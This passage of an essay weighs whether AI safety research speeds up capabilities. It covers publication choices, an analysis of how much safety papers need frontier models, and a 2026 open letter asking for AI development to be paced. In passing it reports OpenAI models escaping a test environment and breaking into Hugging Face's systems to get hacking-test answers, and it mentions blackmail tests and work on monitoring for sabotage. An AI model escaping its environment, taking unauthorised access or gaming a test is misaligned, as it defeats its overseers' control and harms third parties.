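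Interpretability researchers mostly continued to publish. A 2026 analysis of well-known safety research found 104 interpretability papers and posts, the second-highest total of any area. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire all released results. Secrecy clearly did not become the norm, although a count of published work doesn't show how much research went unpublished.

Reporting a paper's effect on capabilities is a milder alternative to withholding the paper. Hendrycks and Mazeika had asked for such reports in 2022. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which describes ways to read and control a model's internal activity, has an appendix with their questionnaire, which includes questions about capabilities externalities. A questionnaire makes authors consider the problem, but they are judging their own work before anyone else has used it. Olsson and colleagues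 could hardly have predicted in 2022 that their research on induction heads would help others design H3. Testing a model's general ability before and after applying a method, as Prasad and colleagues did with Gemma, is more informative about the method itself, though it can't predict later uses either.

### The opposite complaint

By October 2023, some people thought the caution had gone too far. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* argued that the alignment community was "becoming paralyzed" and that slowing AI was becoming an end in itself rather than a way to make AI safer. It said almost any activity could speed up AI in some way, so people who tried to avoid every such effect would end up doing nothing.

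The essay described several costs. If worried people refuse to join AI companies, the companies will still exist but will employ fewer worried people. If they avoid doctorates and technical papers, fewer prominent AI researchers will speak up about risk. If alignment researchers don't share their results, others can't build on them. The author later added that people fear making things worse more than they value making them better, so they believe vague stories about harm and dismiss equally vague stories about benefit.

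A safety researcher replied that these downsides were real, but that people should still think about speed. Some actions bring powerful AI forward by a trivial amount and help safety a lot, while others bring it forward a lot and barely help safety, and people can't tell them apart if they refuse to think about speed. The researcher's rule for at least some cases was that if an idea is important and anyone building powerful AI will have to discover it, there is little harm in waiting for someone else to publish it. An alignment researcher can think about it privately until then and discuss it openly afterwards.

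This person published some ideas and withheld others. They called the decisions "super annoying and stressful" and said they could never know whether they had made the right ones. In the same reply, they noted that MIRI had long kept some ideas secret and that some alignment researchers considered it too cautious. So some people did withhold research because of spillover, but we can't tell from such accounts how many did or whether any of the ideas mattered.

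A related argument concerned a student who was considering a doctorate in machine learning but feared having to do capabilities research. Someone had advised the student to work on nothing important. A critic called this bad advice because people learn most by trying hard to get good results, and one student's effect on when powerful AI arrives is "about zero". Another participant objected that one student's effect on solving alignment is also about zero by that standard, so the student has to compare two small effects. Both agreed that a student who made a dangerous discovery could keep it private. That seems the best answer for most beginners, who are much more likely to learn something than to make such a discovery.

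The published record shows no sign that worry about the tradeoff stopped researchers in general from working. More than half of the contributions scored in the 2026 analysis date from 2025. But they came from annual reviews whose coverage may have grown, and those reviews would not include a researcher who was too worried to start a project. The complaint about paralysis may well describe part of the community in 2023, particularly people discussing these questions online who had not yet settled on a career.

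### Working at a frontier developer

AI companies argued that safety research needed frontier models, which gave researchers a reason to join them. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note a second reason, that advanced models may do some of the alignment research themselves. They still oppose the race to build powerful AI, which such arguments are often used to support.

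People's reasons for joining or staying away were often more personal. In the discussion of Conjecture's essay, one participant thought Anthropic's work probably did more good than harm but felt too uneasy to take part, partly because of moral intuitions that weighing benefits against harms didn't capture. Conjecture then asked why someone would avoid a plan they expected to do good.

Another argument for joining was that if worried researchers stayed away, AI would be built by people who were less worried and might ignore warnings when powerful AI was close. A LessWrong commenter imagined that a fifth of capability researchers were very concerned about alignment and all left to work on it. The commenter guessed that AI progress would slow by only 5 to 10%, because each additional researcher adds less and computing power drives about half of progress. With square-root returns, losing a fifth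 of researchers makes research about 11% slower, which slows overall progress by about 5% if research accounts for half of it.

This argument depends on worried employees being able to influence their companies. *What just happened?* is more pessimistic, arguing that the alignment community helped the three leading companies pursue powerful AI in the name of safety. The essay says this effect is obvious even to outside authors. A worried employee may improve a company's safety work while also making the company more successful and respectable.

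It is easier to study whether researchers need to join an AI lab to get access to models. A 2026 analysis posted on LessWrong examined 521 papers and posts from 2019 to 2025, drawn from three annual reviews of technical AI safety. The analyst had GPT-5.6 Sol read each one and rate how much its main result depended on frontier models. The model scored 477 from 1 to 4 and found too little evidence to score the other 44.

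| Score | Meaning | Example | Share of 477 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result does not depend on experiments with AI models | A mathematical definition of reward hacking | 12.4% |
| 2 | Smaller, older or specialised models were enough | A training method tested on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model | 52.0% |
| 3 | Stronger models helped, but weaker ones also showed the main result | Tests of whether AI agents resort to blackmail | 32.9% |
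| 4 | The result needed a frontier model | Deliberative alignment, tested on o1 | 2.7% |

The scores measure how much a project needed a frontier model, not whether it used one. The blackmail study tested several of the best models of its time but scored 3 because weaker models showed the same behaviour. Only 13 contributions scored 4, which is strong evidence against the claim that safety research in general requires frontier access.

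The more influential research depended more on strong models. Among the 96 scored contributions with the most citations per year, 47.9% scored 3 and 7.3% scored 4. Only seven papers make up that 7.3%, but they are more than half of the 13 that needed a frontier model. Where the origin of the work was known, frontier developers helped produce 52.0% of the highly cited work, compared with 36.3% of all work. Their models may explain the difference, but they also have more money, more famous researchers and larger audiences.

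The need for access varied by subject. All 43 theoretical contributions scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of those on interpretability. Of the contributions on testing models for dangerous behaviour and abilities, 62.5% scored 3. Research on controlling and monitoring models that might be untrustworthy had the largest share of 4s, at 8.9%. It is hard to test whether a monitor can catch skilled sabotage if the model being monitored isn't capable of it. Someone working on theory therefore has little scientific reason to join a frontier developer, but someone working on monitoring has more.

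The ratings are approximate. The analyst labelled ten contributions by hand and agreed with the AI classifier on five. The other five differed by one level, usually with the classifier giving a 3 and the analyst a 2. Even with instructions designed to favour frontier dependence, the classifier gave a 4 to only 5% of a sample of 100 contributions. The low share of 4s is therefore fairly robust, but the 32.9% share of contributions that stronger models helped may be too high.

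A score of 4 can also be hard to interpret. Deliberative alignment got a 4 partly because OpenAI's researchers hadn't tested it on any weaker model, which doesn't show that it would have failed on one. On the other hand, the reviews can't include unpublished work inside AI companies, where research that needs frontier models is most likely to be.

The data can't show how capability progress affected safety research, because nobody can observe the safety research that would have happened without it. Llama 2 was not a frontier model in 2024, but it existed only because the frontier had advanced in earlier years. There is a hint of this dependence in the scores. Before 2023, 88.0% of contributions scored 1 or 2. The share fell to 61.3% in 2023, as researchers began to use capable chat models, and stayed near that level through 2025. Christiano's experience with research that built on RLHF was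 similar. The analysis therefore supports the limited conclusion that most safety researchers could have worked with models a step behind the frontier, but many of them benefited from models made possible by other people's capability research.

### Asking for a way to slow down

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". An early version had 1,171 signatures, and Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, later reported 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Pachocki. Jan Leike, John Schulman and Chris Olah, who had all shaped the research in dispute, also signed. Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on RLHF, was now at Anthropic,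 and Schulman had become chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines.

Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter asked for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown, so people could sign it even if they thought a slowdown was premature. This makes the number of signatures a more impressive sign of concern, but less informative about how many employees wanted slower progress.

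The letter gives two main reasons. AI companies may be close to automating AI research, which could make capabilities advance faster than people can understand or control them. And competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. The letter does not mention spillover from safety research.

Individual signatories added their own comments:

- Schulman wanted everyone to know that coordination might become necessary, and hoped companies would start designing it voluntarily.
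- Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that improves AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.
- Dawn Song of Meta cited tests in which AI agents found and exploited real software vulnerabilities. She thought society should prepare before a crisis, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter*.
- Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports his comment and one from Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who hoped any new rules would not become excessive.

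None of these reasons concerns safety research that accidentally sped up AI. A security incident earlier that month was probably more important. OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to a hacking test. In *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Hadas Gold of CNN (2026) reported that Altman connected the incident to the question of how fast AI should advance.

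The letter didn't mention spillover, but its signatories didn't necessarily think it was zero. Pachocki wrote later that year that progress in alignment was closely intertwined with general progress. But by 2026 companies were spending far more on capabilities than on safety, and their own models were doing a growing share of the research. For someone worried about speed, these were larger causes to address than the side effects of alignment papers.

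The companies' stated positions were close to their employees', so the letter was not simply a protest by employees against their employers. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea of tools for pacing AI. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down.

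Axios's title refers to a standard problem in game theory, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate with numbers. If two developers both hold back, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each developer scores more by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would score more if they both held back than if they both raced. The letter calls for a way to make mutual restraint possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these numbers are wrong for powerful AI, because racing is so dangerous that even the likely winner would do better to seek cooperation.

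The companies' behaviour changed less than their statements. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than four months after the letter, despite the model's "High" rating for AI self-improvement. The release is consistent with the letter, which says that nobody can slow down alone, but it also means that the companies had not yet given up much by supporting pacing.

Spillover did come up when people tried to turn the letter into rules. Besides its minimums for safety compute, the AI Futures Project proposed that companies automate AI research only with models at least nine months old. Ideally, the rule would exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but exempting safety research would again require telling it apart from capability research, and would risk spillover. If the exceptions made the rule too complicated or too easy to exploit, the group would drop them, and safety researchers would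 have to work with older models too.
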